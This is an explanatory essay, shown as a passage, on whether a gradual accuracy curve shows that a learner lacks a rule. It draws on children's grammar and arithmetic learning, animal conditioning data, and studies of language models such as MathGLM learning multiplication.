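# Whether a gradual accuracy curve shows that a model lacks a rule or is still acquiring one

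## The argument from a gradual curve to the absence of a rule

An accuracy curve plots the share of correct answers a learner gives against something that grows, such as the learner's age, the amount of training or the size of the problems. Psychologists draw these curves for children and machine-learning researchers draw them for neural networks, and people in both fields have used the shape of the curve to decide what the learner knows. Some have argued that a learner whose accuracy climbs slowly cannot have picked up a rule, because a rule would have arrived all at once and worked every time from then on. They have applied this argument to how children learn grammar and to whether language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can multiply. The argument also matters to anyone who has to decide from rising test scores whether a model has gained an ability that could do harm.

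Here, a rule is a procedure that gives the right answer for every case of a kind, however unlike the cases the learner has already met. Long multiplication is a rule because it works for any two numbers of any length, even if nobody has multiplied them before. A heuristic is a shortcut that gives the right answer only for some cases. For example, "multiply the leading digits and add the zeros" gets 300 × 200 right and 347 × 218 wrong. A learner may also just recall an answer. "Strategy" means whatever method produced the answer on one attempt, whether a rule, a heuristic or recall. A learner who has a rule can still make execution errors, as when a person who knows long multiplication perfectly well occasionally drops a carry.

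The argument then runs:

1. A learner that acquires a rule improves suddenly.
2. This learner improved gradually.
3. So this learner has not acquired a rule.

The argument is a valid modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P), so any dispute has to be about the premises. The second premise depends on measurement and can be wrong when data are thin. Researchers have looked at records of the same child and disagreed about whether his past tenses arrived in a jump, though better data could in principle settle this. The main dispute is over the first premise, which is a claim about how a learner acquires a rule and what it does with the rule afterwards. No single curve can establish that claim.

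### Brown's statement of the premise

In *A First Language* (1973), the psychologist Roger Brown traced how children acquire fourteen grammatical morphemes, small pieces such as verb endings and articles that are missing from their first sentences. He and his students studied three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, between 1962 and 1966, according to TalkBank, which archives the transcripts. The children acquired the morphemes gradually. For a considerable period, a child would use an ending in some of the sentences that required it and omit it from others. Brown thought this fit poorly with the idea that learning grammar means learning rules, because rules "either apply or do not apply". He added, "One would expect rule acquisition to be sudden."

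James McClelland and Karalyn Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), quoted that passage against the linguist and psychologist Steven Pinker. On Pinker's account, a child works out the English past-tense rule in something like a "Eureka" moment. The rule adds the regular ending to any verb stem, regardless of the verb's meaning, sound or frequency. McClelland and Patterson favoured a connectionist account, in which a network of simple units learns through many small adjustments to the connections between them and contains no explicit rule. In their reading, Pinker's theory predicts sudden acquisition and their own predicts gradual acquisition. They judged that the children's records showed gradual acquisition.

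This argument is fair against Pinker, who had committed himself to the claim that rules are acquired suddenly. It is much weaker as a general test for rules, and McClelland and Patterson came close to saying so. They allowed that a model could have rules that "strengthen gradually with experience" and produce probabilistic outcomes, and that with a few further features, the evidence might not distinguish it from a connectionist model. A theorist who proposes such rules has no reason to accept the first premise, so a gradual curve does not refute the theory.

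### Three kinds of curve

Brown plotted accuracy against age. Research on language models uses three different horizontal axes, and the argument means something different on each.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in much work on arithmetic, a single digit. The network's behaviour depends on many numbers called parameters, which start out random. At each training step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a batch of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. The seed is the random starting point that distinguishes training runs with the same settings. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that researchers save partway through training to test later.

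MathGLM is a convenient example. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, trained it from scratch on 50 million records of arithmetic, with each digit as its own token. They built four sizes, from 10 million to 2 billion parameters, and the largest took 155,000 steps. The numbers in the training records had at most five digits. To extend the range, the researchers later added 50,000 records with numbers of up to twelve digits and trained for another 20,000 steps. Their scores for multiplication alone, in percent, were:

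| Digits in each number | 10M parameters | 100M | 500M | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 91.4 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 94.9 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 89.9 |

Each column shows how one trained model's accuracy changes with problem size, so it doesn't show learning. Each row shows how accuracy changes with model size, and every point is a separately trained model. A curve against training, the nearest thing to Brown's curve against age, would need checkpoints of a single model, which the table doesn't include. The table therefore doesn't show whether the largest model reached its 89.9 percent on five-digit products suddenly or gradually.

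Accuracy can fall far more steeply with problem size than MathGLM's does. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 100 products of each size. The model's accuracy was 97 percent for two-digit numbers, 60 percent for three-digit, 6 percent for four-digit and 0 percent for five-digit. Yang and colleagues measured only 30.3 percent for GPT-4 on three-digit numbers, about half as high, so accuracy at a given size evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

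### Marcus on MathGLM

In *Math is hard* (20 October 2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used MathGLM to argue that language models do not learn multiplication at all. The model's accuracy fell steadily as the numbers got longer, while a pocket calculator, which has the algorithm built in, would have scored 100 percent throughout. Marcus concluded that MathGLM was "generalizing by similarity", doing better on problems in or near its training data, and that a language model "never induces such an algorithm". He connected this to his work with Pinker in the early 1990s, when they argued that children learn regular verbs in an abstract way that the neural networks of the day could not match.

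Marcus gave the largest model's score on five-digit multiplication as 85.16 percent, but that score comes from a test that mixes several operations, on which accuracy falls to 41.05 percent at twelve digits. The model scored 89.9 percent on five-digit multiplication alone. Accuracy falls with length on both tests, so the correction barely affects his argument.

Unlike Brown, who expected accuracy to jump as the child got older, Marcus expected it to stay flat as the numbers got longer. But both assumed that a rule governs every case from the moment the learner has it. Yuntian Deng relied on much the same idea in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), where he said that a high-school student who has learned to multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten-digit ones, while a language model typically can't. That seems right about the student's method, but less obviously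 right about the student's score, which would probably drop a little with every extra digit.

Yang and colleagues looked at the same results and concluded the opposite, that MathGLM "learns the underlying calculation rules". There are about 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Even if every one of the 50 million original records had contained ten different five-digit products, the training data would have covered only about 6 percent of them, so a model that gets nine in ten right is not looking answers up. This is a strong point in their favour, but Marcus said the model generalised by similarity, not by lookup, and a high score on unfamiliar products falls well short of refuting him.

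Marcus has kept to this position, and in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) he traced it to a 1998 paper and his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The MathGLM figures are now dated. They describe small models from 2023 that wrote out the intermediate results of a long expression but gave each individual product without any working. Within weeks of the post, *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reported a 12-layer network that could directly output the product of two 15-digit numbers. Much more evidence has since appeared on whether Marcus was right to say "never".

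### Four ways to get a smooth curve

Even if a learner acquires a rule in a single step, the first premise does not follow. It also requires that the learner use the rule on every later attempt, that it make no slips in applying the rule, and that the curve describe one learner on one kind of problem. If any of these three conditions fails, a learner with a rule can have a smooth curve. A fourth possible explanation for a smooth curve, the one Marcus had in mind, is that the learner never acquires a rule.

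A learner with no rule can improve gradually by accumulating heuristics, each of which covers a few more cases. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something like this in several language models. They traced basic arithmetic to a sparse set of neurons, each of which implemented a simple heuristic. One type, for instance, became active when a number in the problem fell within a certain range. Together, these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and they were already the main source of correct answers early in training. Where this is the right explanation for a gradual curve, the argument's conclusion that the model lacks a rule is true.

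A second learner has the rule but uses it only some of the time. Say a child's old method gets 40 percent of problems right and a newly discovered rule gets all of them right. Accuracy is 46 percent when the child uses the rule on a tenth of attempts, and 70 percent when the child uses it on half. If the child uses the rule more often over the course of a year, accuracy rises, although the child had the rule from the start.

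Accuracy can also rise gradually when the learner applies the rule every time and gets better at carrying it out. Long multiplication of two five-digit numbers takes 25 one-digit products, leaving aside the additions. If each product has an independent 1 percent chance of a slip, the answer will be right 78 percent of the time. If practice gradually reduces that chance to 0.1 percent, accuracy gradually rises to 98 percent. Execution errors would also make accuracy fall as problems get larger, as it does in Marcus's curve. Two twelve-digit numbers take 144 one-digit products, so with a 1 percent chance of a slip on each, a learner with a perfectly good rule would get only 24 percent of the answers right.

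A constant slip rate per step doesn't fully explain MathGLM's scores. The largest model scored 98.3 percent on three-digit numbers, which would correspond to a slip rate of about 0.2 percent per one-digit product. At that rate it should have scored about 95 percent on five-digit numbers, but it scored 89.9 percent. Accuracy therefore fell more than the extra steps alone would predict. Longer carries may make each step harder, or Marcus may have been right that the model had no procedure. Total scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

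The last explanation is averaging. If twenty children each go from never using an ending to always using it, but in different months, the group average rises gradually even though no individual child's use does. The same thing can happen within one learner when a test combines items, or parts of items, that the learner masters at different times. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) split the training loss for multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit by answer digit and by subtask. The overall curve combined losses that fell at different times, and the loss on one subtask stayed flat before it dropped, apparently because that subtask depended on another. Accuracy can also vary across digits in a fully trained model. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) scored Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B digit by digit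 on products of numbers with three to five digits. Both got more than 95 percent of the first and last digits right, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 percent.

Several of these can happen together. A child might use a rule on half of all problems, make mistakes on some of those, and use heuristics for the rest. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, since a sudden jump in accuracy on one type of problem may only mean that the learner has found a good heuristic for that type.

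A model that scores zero may still be following a rule, just not the correct one. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) describes a small model trained only on two-digit multiplication. It got 99.4 percent of two-digit products right, 0.1 percent of three-digit products and none of the longer ones. But between 88 and 98 percent of its answers on numbers of three to nine digits matched what the paper calls the "modular truth", the output of a different but definite function, so the model was applying a consistent but incorrect procedure to long numbers.

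## What a gradual curve can and cannot tell apart

When a learner alternates between a rule and an older strategy, a short formula gives its accuracy. Let *s* be the rule's share of use, meaning the fraction of attempts on which the learner uses the rule. The learner uses the old strategy on the remaining fraction, 1 − *s*. Right answers come from both, so

accuracy = *s* × (accuracy of the rule) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy of the old strategy).

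The child from the previous section gets 40 percent of problems right with the old strategy. If we allow for occasional slips, the child gets 98 percent right with the new rule, rather than all of them.

| Rule's share of use (%) | Right answers from the rule (% of all problems) | Right answers from the old strategy (% of all problems) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 36 | 46 |
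| 30 | 29.4 | 28 | 57 |
| 50 | 49 | 20 | 69 |
| 80 | 78.4 | 8 | 86 |
| 100 | 98 | 0 | 98 |

With these numbers the formula simplifies to 40 + 58*s* percent, so the accuracy curve has the same shape as the curve of the share of use, scaled to the range from 40 to 98 percent. Accuracy takes as long to rise as the child takes to drop the old strategy, whether that is a weekend or a year.

Psychologists who study memory use the same mixture formula. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) uses one standard model of recognition tests as an illustration. In this model, a person recognises a word from an earlier list with probability *D* and otherwise guesses that it was there with probability *g*, so the chance of correctly saying yes is *D* + (1 − *D*)*g*. Here the rule is recognition, which never fails, and the old strategy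 is guessing.

### One improving ability gives the same scores

A second child might have only one method and get steadily better at it. On every problem, this child's chance of success is 40 percent at first, then 46, 57, 69, 86 and finally 98, which produces the same accuracy curve as the first child's.

If the first child picks a strategy at random on each attempt, regardless of the problem and of what came before, even a finer statistic such as the spread of the scores can't separate the two children. When that child's share of use is 50 percent, each answer from either child has a 69 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. On tests of ten problems, both children average 6.9 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Any particular sequence of right and wrong answers is equally likely from either child, so collecting more answers marked only right or wrong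 would not help a researcher tell them apart.

Real learners may not choose so randomly. If the first child picks a strategy at the start of each ten-problem test and sticks with it, about half the tests will score near 10 and the other half near 4, while the second child's scores will cluster around 7. Neuroscientists use this kind of persistence in hidden Markov models, which treat behaviour as depending on an unobserved state that tends to last a while before changing. *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* applied one to mice in a task where the rewarded choice occasionally switches. Some mice progressed from adjusting their choices after each reward to inferring when a switch had happened. Many of those still mixed the two approaches as experts, and one was doing so on day 30 of training. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities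 of learning* fitted a more flexible model to over 100 mice learning to detect visual contrast. The model allowed for new behaviours and for slow changes in existing ones, because a single animal's learning can involve both.

When choices really are random, researchers need to record more than right or wrong, and the simplest thing to add is the answer itself. For 347 × 218, a child who multiplies the leading digits and adds the zeros will write 60,000, while a child who does long multiplication will write 75,646. If a child's answers to problems like this are split between exact products and leading-digit estimates, the child is using two strategies. A child with one unreliable method would be more likely to produce near misses such as 75,546. Problems on which rival strategies give different answers are called diagnostic items, and a test without any can't distinguish the strategies, however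 long it is.

Response times can also help. If one strategy is slower than the other, their response-time distributions cross at a time when both are equally likely to produce a response. Every mixture of the two distributions passes through that point, however often the learner uses each strategy. Van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014), in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, call this the fixed-point property and provide software to test for it. *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* illustrates it with one strategy that averages 700 milliseconds and another that averages 500, with standard deviations of 200 and 100. If both distributions are bell-shaped, they cross at about 624 milliseconds, and just under 2 percent of responses will fall in the ten milliseconds around that time whatever the mixture.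 (They also cross a second time, among the very fast responses.) If a learner with only one method speeds up, the whole distribution would shift instead.

Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023) explain in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions* that the test needs conditions under which the learner uses the two processes in different proportions. A common point is then evidence for a mixture, and its absence is evidence against one. The test is harder to apply to learning, because a child who uses a rule more often probably also gets quicker at it, which moves the crossing point. It is also little use for a language model that answers directly, since the model does much the same amount of computation for each token however it arrives at the answer.

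The most direct evidence of the method a learner used is visible working, such as a child counting on their fingers or a written carry. It can mislead if the learner writes down one method and uses another, but unlike a score, it gives evidence about each attempt separately.

### Averaging over learners

The mixture formula also describes the averaging problem from the previous section, in which children switch to a rule completely and permanently, but at different times. If *s* is the fraction of children who have switched, the group's average rises from 40 to 98 percent through the same intermediate values, such as 57 and 69, even though no individual child ever has those accuracies.

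Psychologists have long known that an average learning curve can misrepresent how individuals learn. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, quotes Krechevsky insisting in the 1930s that researchers study "the actual individual as an individual". In 1956 William Estes warned that an average curve could come from infinitely many different sets of individual curves. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrated his point with 50 simulated learners. Each answered at about chance until some block of trials and almost perfectly afterwards, and the block of the jump varied widely. The average showed "what *no participant was doing*", a smooth rise across 100 blocks.

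The match with gradual learning can be exact. Suppose every child who hasn't yet switched has the same chance, *c*, of switching on each trial. After *t* trials, a fraction (1 − *c*)^*t* of the children have still not switched, so the group averages 98 − 58(1 − *c*)^*t* percent. Now take a single learner who never jumps, but on each trial closes a fraction *c* of the remaining gap to 98 percent. The gap starts at 58 points and after *t* trials is 58(1 − *c*)^*t*, which gives the same curve. With *c* at 5 percent, both reach about 70 percent after 14 trials. Harris (2011) notes in *The acquisition of conditioned responding* that the traditional theory of conditioning predicts this shape. In that theory, each trial strengthens an association in proportion to how much is left to learn. A smooth group average therefore fits gradual strengthening and abrupt switching equally well.

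Averaging distorts some shapes but not others. Erdfelder and colleagues point out that averaging straight lines always gives a straight line, but averaging exponential curves with different rates doesn't give an exponential curve. Averaging distorts steps the most, because the average of steps that occur at different times may contain no step.

In 2004 the psychologists Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued that this had misled research on conditioning. On their view an animal gathers evidence about when or how often food will arrive, and starts responding at full strength once the evidence passes a threshold. They went back to data from several kinds of conditioning experiment, including one in which pigeons learn to peck a key, and looked at each animal separately. Individual animals respond erratically from trial to trial, so they fitted a Weibull function to each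 animal's record. It has the form

response rate = *M* × (1 − e^(−(*t*/*L*)^*k*)),

where *t* is the trial number, *M* is the final rate, *L* sets how long the rise takes to arrive, and *k* sets how abrupt it is. When *k* is 1, the curve is the traditional gradual one, and the animal needs about 22 times as many trials to reach 90 percent of its final rate as to reach 10 percent. When *k* is 10, it needs only 1.4 times as many, which looks like a step. The function can take either form, so it doesn't settle the issue in advance. The individual rises turned out to be more abrupt than an incremental theory would lead one to expect.

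Harris used the same method and got a different answer. He trained 23 rats with a 30-second light or sound that always ended with a food pellet, 20 times a day for 18 days. On each trial he counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. He excluded one rat that had nearly stopped responding. The other 22 took an average of 129 trials, or more than six days of training, to go from 10 to 90 percent of their final rate. Individual rats took from 7 to 357 trials, so at least one changed almost in a step. A different way of subtracting the baseline reduced the average to 97 trials. Both averages come from curves measured separately for each rat, so averaging across rats can't explain the gradual rise.

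Although averaging can hide real jumps, Harris also found that aligning records can create false ones. Gallistel and colleagues had supplied an algorithm that finds the trial at which an animal's response rate changes most sharply. When Harris aligned the 22 records at those trials and averaged them, responding rose abruptly from one trial to the next. He then simulated 22 rats whose learning was perfectly smooth, added random variation of about the size he had seen in the real rats, and repeated the procedure. The simulated rats showed almost the same jump. The algorithm tends to pick trials where chance variation produced a large change, so aligning the records at those trials turns the noise into a step.

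Harris's rat data don't rule out a threshold. He grants that a theory like Gallistel's could explain slow rises if the threshold, or the evidence the animal compares with it, varied a lot from trial to trial. A rat would then respond on only some trials, and more often as the evidence accumulated, so the mixture formula would apply within a single animal. In Harris and Gallistel (2024), *Information, certainty, and learning*, some rats needed about a hundred times as many trials as others in the same group before they began to respond. Averaging over such a group would smooth out any sudden rises in individual rats' responding.

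People's records are mixed too. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* summarises a study by Yoni Donner and Joseph Hardy of about 25,000 people who had each practised online tasks more than 500 times. The average curves were very smooth, but a single smooth curve best described only 14 to 22 percent of individuals, depending on the task. The rest were better described by smooth stretches separated by one to three breaks. Those people improved both gradually and in steps, which is hard to explain with a theory that permits only one or the other.

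### Accuracy before the last error

In the early 1960s psychologists developed a sharper test for sudden learning, which doesn't require guessing where the jump occurred. It starts from a model of all-or-none learning, in which the learner guesses, with a constant chance of being right, until a single step after which every answer is right. In this model, a learner who makes an error hasn't yet learned, so every trial before the last error was a guess. If researchers discard everything from the last error onwards, accuracy on the remaining trials should therefore be flat, whereas it should rise if learning is gradual.

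Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, applied this test to seven sets of data from children, adults and rats. In one experiment, 48 children of first-grade age saw two small sets of objects on each trial and pressed a button to say whether the sets were the same. No child saw the same display twice, so remembering particular answers did not help. The ordinary accuracy curve rose, but accuracy before the last error stayed at around 80 percent. Across all seven data sets, Suppes and Ginsberg ran 16 tests for a change in accuracy before the last error, and none was statistically significant.

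They then noticed that accuracy before the last error did tend to rise a little, and that their method could have hidden a larger rise. They had averaged by trial number, which combined a quick child's tenth trial, perhaps the last before mastery, with a slow child's tenth trial, which came near the beginning. When they instead divided each learner's trials before the last error into quarters and averaged by quarter, six of the ten groups they could examine showed a significant change. Among children who had learned to recognise the numbers 4 and 5 in binary, accuracy rose from 62 percent in the first quarter to 82 percent in the last. Three of the five groups of kindergarteners learning shapes and angles still showed no significant change. Neither did the children comparing sets, though they started at 83 percent accuracy and had little room to improve.

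The rise came mostly in the last quarter, and Suppes and Ginsberg estimated that the simple model accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the data. They sketched a compromise in which a problem has two elements and the learning of each is all-or-none. Accuracy before the last error is then at one of two levels, the second halfway between the first and 100 percent, so learning the whole problem looks partly gradual.

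A learner with overlapping strategies would also fail the test. The child in the table has a rule from the second row onwards. While the child is still making errors, nearly all of them from the old strategy, the child uses the rule more and more often, so accuracy on the trials before the last error climbs. A researcher who concluded from this climb that the child had no rule would be wrong from the second row on.

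Slips also cause trouble, even for a learner who acquires the rule in one step and uses it every time. With a 2 percent chance of a slip per problem, such a learner has an 87 percent chance of making at least one error in the next hundred problems. The "last error" may then come long after the learning, and the trials before it will include many on which the learner already knew the rule. Suppes and Ginsberg knew that young children make occasional mistakes that don't indicate incomplete learning. In the sets experiment they counted a child as having learned after 16 right answers in a row and ignored any later errors. That seems sensible, but it makes the result depend on a decision about which errors count.

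A learner can also pass the test without having learned a rule. One of the data sets came from an experiment by Gordon Bower in which 29 undergraduates learned whether each of ten pairs of consonants went with the number 1 or the number 2. The numbers were assigned at random, so there was no rule to find. By the seventh trial the students were right 96 percent of the time overall, while accuracy on the pairs they hadn't yet learned was still close to 50 percent. They had memorised the answers, and they seem to have learned each one suddenly.

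Adults sometimes learn a rule in just the way Brown expected. Smith and Ell studied people sorting striped patterns into two categories according to a simple rule. They aligned each person's record at the block where a long run of good performance began. Accuracy averaged 56 percent before that point and 97 percent after it, and nearly all of the change came between one block of six trials and the next. The same kind of alignment gave a misleading result in Harris's analysis, and Smith and Ell knew it could exaggerate a jump, because any high-scoring block just before the run would have counted as part of it. So they simulated 676 combinations of ability before and after the jump and found that the exaggeration was negligible for a change this big. The rats' responses varied so much from trial to trial that chance alone could produce a jump, which wasn't true of these adults. The first premise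 of the argument from gradual curves therefore holds for some learners and some rules, but not in general.

### Answers that need many steps

The previous section's calculation for long multiplication is one case of a general formula. If each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chances of success multiply, so all *n* steps succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Trabasso and Bower (1964) tested the assumption of independence on people in *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*. They asked 120 college students to sort cards into four categories that depended on two features, colour and shape. A third of the students had to work out both parts. Another third were given the shape part and learned only the colour part, and the rest did the reverse. If the two parts are independent, multiplying the accuracies of the two groups that learned one part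 should give the accuracy of the group that learned both. The predicted and actual accuracies differed by an average of only 2.3 percentage points over the first ten blocks of five trials. The test works whether people learn each part suddenly or gradually, because the multiplication doesn't depend on how they reached their accuracy.

The students' errors also contained information missing from the scores. When students missorted an orange circle, only 11 percent of their errors put it with the blue triangles, which share neither of its features. Random errors would have put it there a third of the time. Many of the wrong answers evidently came from students who had already learned one of the features.

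The formula has an awkward consequence for tests that use exact-match scoring, where an answer counts only if every part of it is correct. Suppose a learner's accuracy on single steps rises by five points at a time. Its accuracy on whole answers, in percent, is then:

| Accuracy on one step | 5 steps | 25 steps | 144 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
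| 90 | 59 | 7 | 0 |
| 95 | 77 | 28 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The learner's per-step accuracy grew by the same amount every time, but on 25-step problems it appears to make almost no progress and then master the task quickly. On 144-step problems, its whole-answer accuracy appears to stay near zero until it jumps to nearly 100 percent. For small improvements, a 1 percent gain in per-step accuracy raises whole-answer accuracy on an *n*-step problem by about *n* percent of its current value, so longer problems produce a steeper curve once accuracy starts to rise. Anyone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the learner had suddenly acquired a rule.

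The jump in the table partly reflects the assumption that the last five points of per-step accuracy are as easy to gain as the others, when they are usually harder. If the per-step failure rate halves at regular intervals, from 16 percent to 8, 4, 2 and 1, accuracy on 25-step problems rises gradually, from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and 78. So exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden, but it doesn't always.

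The formula also fails when errors cluster in some problems. A model that misreads one problem in five and does everything else perfectly has a per-step accuracy of 80 percent. It gets 80 percent of 25-step problems right, while the formula predicts 0.4 percent. Reporting per-step accuracy alongside the whole-answer score is an easy way to check whether the formula holds.

### How far a smooth curve should move the odds

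A smooth curve is still some evidence that a learner lacks a rule if learners without a rule produce smooth curves more often than learners with one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the learner lacks a rule after seeing the curve equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a smooth curve from a learner without a rule divided by the probability of one from a learner with a rule. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

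Suppose that before seeing the curve, a researcher thinks the learner is equally likely to have a rule or not, and that 90 percent of learners without a rule improve smoothly. A researcher who agrees with Brown might say that only 5 percent of learners with a rule do. A smooth curve then multiplies the odds against a rule by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the probability that the learner has no rule from 50 to 95 percent. Another researcher, who thinks that overlapping strategies and slips are common, might say 70 percent instead of 5. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.3, and the probability rises only to 56 percent. Someone who gives the two views equal weight would use 37.5 percent and get a probability of 71 percent.

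Better evidence can easily outweigh this. Say that both researchers now test the learner on numbers far longer than any it has practised on, and that it does well. Perhaps 60 percent of learners with a rule would manage that, since some would slip too often over so many steps, but only 3 percent of learners without one. That multiplies the odds in favour of a rule by 20. The second researcher ends up 94 percent confident that the learner has a rule. Even the researcher who agrees with Brown goes from 5 percent to 53. (Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, once one knows whether a learner has a rule, the shape of its curve reveals nothing more about how it will do on long numbers.)

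The two researchers saw the same curve and disagreed only about how often a learner with a rule improves smoothly. To settle this, they need to study learners whose strategy on each problem is known, such as the children the psychologist Robert Siegler watched as they worked, rather than collect more curves of the same kind.

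## Children's strategies recorded problem by problem

According to Siegler's overlapping waves theory, children usually know several strategies for the same kind of problem and use them side by side. Each strategy's share of use rises and falls over time, so an old strategy can still be common long after a child has found a better one. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists had instead described children as reasoning in one way at age five, for example, and in another at seven, with a short transition between the two. Siegler came to think that this pattern was largely a product of how psychologists collected their data.

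Comparing a group of five-year-olds with a group of seven-year-olds can't test this theory, because the waves happen between those ages. Siegler and Crowley (1991), in *The microgenetic method*, recommended that researchers observe individual children throughout the period of change, test them often relative to the speed of the change, and analyse every trial to work out how the child reached the answer. ("Microgenetic" refers to the small-scale origins of learning, not to genes.) In a typical study, a researcher films a child solving a problem, asks how the child did it, and repeats this with more problems over several weeks.

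### One average, five strategies

Young children who add 3 and 6 mostly do one of three things. Some count from one, often by raising three fingers, raising six more and then counting all nine. Some start from the larger number and count on, saying "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the min strategy because the number of counts equals the minimum of the two numbers. Others simply recall that the answer is 9. Both ways of counting are rules in the sense used here, since they work for any two whole numbers if the child can count high enough, but recall is not a rule because it covers only sums the child has already seen.

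From the early 1970s, the standard view was that first- and second-graders always use the min strategy. If so, their solution times should rise linearly with the smaller number, as studies across Europe and North America found. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Siegler timed children but also asked them after each sum how they had solved it. Siegler's *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988) summarises the results. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose in line with the smaller number, but the children reported using the min strategy on only 36 percent of trials. They described five strategies, including breaking a sum into easier ones and guessing, and most children used at least three.

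The solution times supported the children's reports. On trials where a child reported the min strategy, the smaller number accounted for 86 percent of the variance in solution times, more than in the earlier studies. On trials where a child reported a different strategy, the smaller number never accounted for as much as 40 percent.

So the average fitted a theory that was wrong about nearly two-thirds of the trials. This probably happened because the total tends to increase with the smaller of the two numbers being added. A larger total takes longer to count to from one and is harder to recall, so the average time would rise with the smaller number whichever strategy children used.

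### The slow spread of the min strategy

Siegler and his graduate student Eric Jenkins wanted to observe children discovering the min strategy. They looked for four- and five-year-olds who could add by counting from one but showed no sign of knowing the min strategy, and gave them sums to solve in about 30 sessions. According to Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, the study, which Siegler and Jenkins published in 1989, followed eight children for eleven weeks. After each problem, the researchers asked how the child had solved it, said whether the answer was right, and gave a gold star if it was. As far as the researchers could tell, the children's school taught only counting from one.

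Seven of the eight children discovered the min strategy during the study. According to Siegler, some found it within the first five sessions and others only after the twenty-fifth. His preliminary report gives the total as nine children rather than eight. The discovery was usually undramatic. Children first used the strategy on sums such as 2 + 5 and 4 + 1, and a few had already solved the same sum by an older method. They were slower than usual on the problem where they discovered the strategy and on the one just before it, but the problems weren't especially hard for them, and failure had not driven them to a new method.

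After discovering the min strategy, the children mostly kept counting from one. In the eighth week, Siegler and Jenkins introduced sums such as 2 + 23, where counting from one is long and error-prone but the min strategy, counting up from 23, takes only two counts. Within two sessions, use of the min strategy rose from 15 to 65 percent of the trials on which children counted at all, and it remained common when ordinary sums returned. By then, a child who had found the strategy in the first five sessions had known it for about five weeks.

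The accounts disagree about whether the hard sums also led children to discover the min strategy. Siegler's 1988 report suggested that they did. Jones and VanLehn say that no child first used the strategy on one of these sums, although the list of first uses they quote from the 1989 book includes 1 + 24. This disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion about children who already had the strategy. They used it on a much larger share of problems because the problems changed, and they had the same rule before and after.

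Whether a child noticed the discovery also seems to have mattered. Some children could explain the new method the first time they used it, and one called it a "smart answer". Others insisted that they had counted from one when the tape showed that they hadn't. The children who seemed aware of the strategy later used it on about 60 percent of the trials on which they counted, and the others used it on less than 10 percent. These figures are rough because only seven children discovered the strategy, and they were divided into two groups. Consistent with these figures, Crowley and Siegler found in *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children's Strategy Learning* that explanations helped children persist with a new strategy when older ones might have interfered.

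A child can also find a rule, use it consistently and then drop it. Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved quickly by saying the first number without calculating. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) reports that children who practiced only problems of this type, once they had discovered the shortcut, used it on the remaining problems that day. A week later, fewer than 35 percent of them used it on any of the first four problems, but by the end of that session more than 90 percent were using it again. A single average per week would have hidden both the jump in use and the relapse.

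These studies are the clearest evidence against the first premise of the argument from gradual curves. A child can have a rule and, for weeks, use it on only a minority of the problems it would solve. *Learning in Waves*, by the science journalist Bruce Bower, reports that Siegler summarised the field's microgenetic studies, about 50 by 2001, as showing that learning is usually gradual and that children often go back to older strategies after discovering better ones. Siegler had largely built this field, so this section also covers cases that fit his theory less well, after explaining how the waves relate to accuracy.

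### Multiplication and the shape of the waves

Patrick Lemaire and Siegler, in *Four Aspects of Strategic Change* (1995), tested French second-graders three times during the year they learned to multiply. They found four separate sources of improvement: the children acquired new strategies, used the better of their existing strategies more often, carried out each strategy faster and more accurately, and got better at choosing which strategy to use on which problem.

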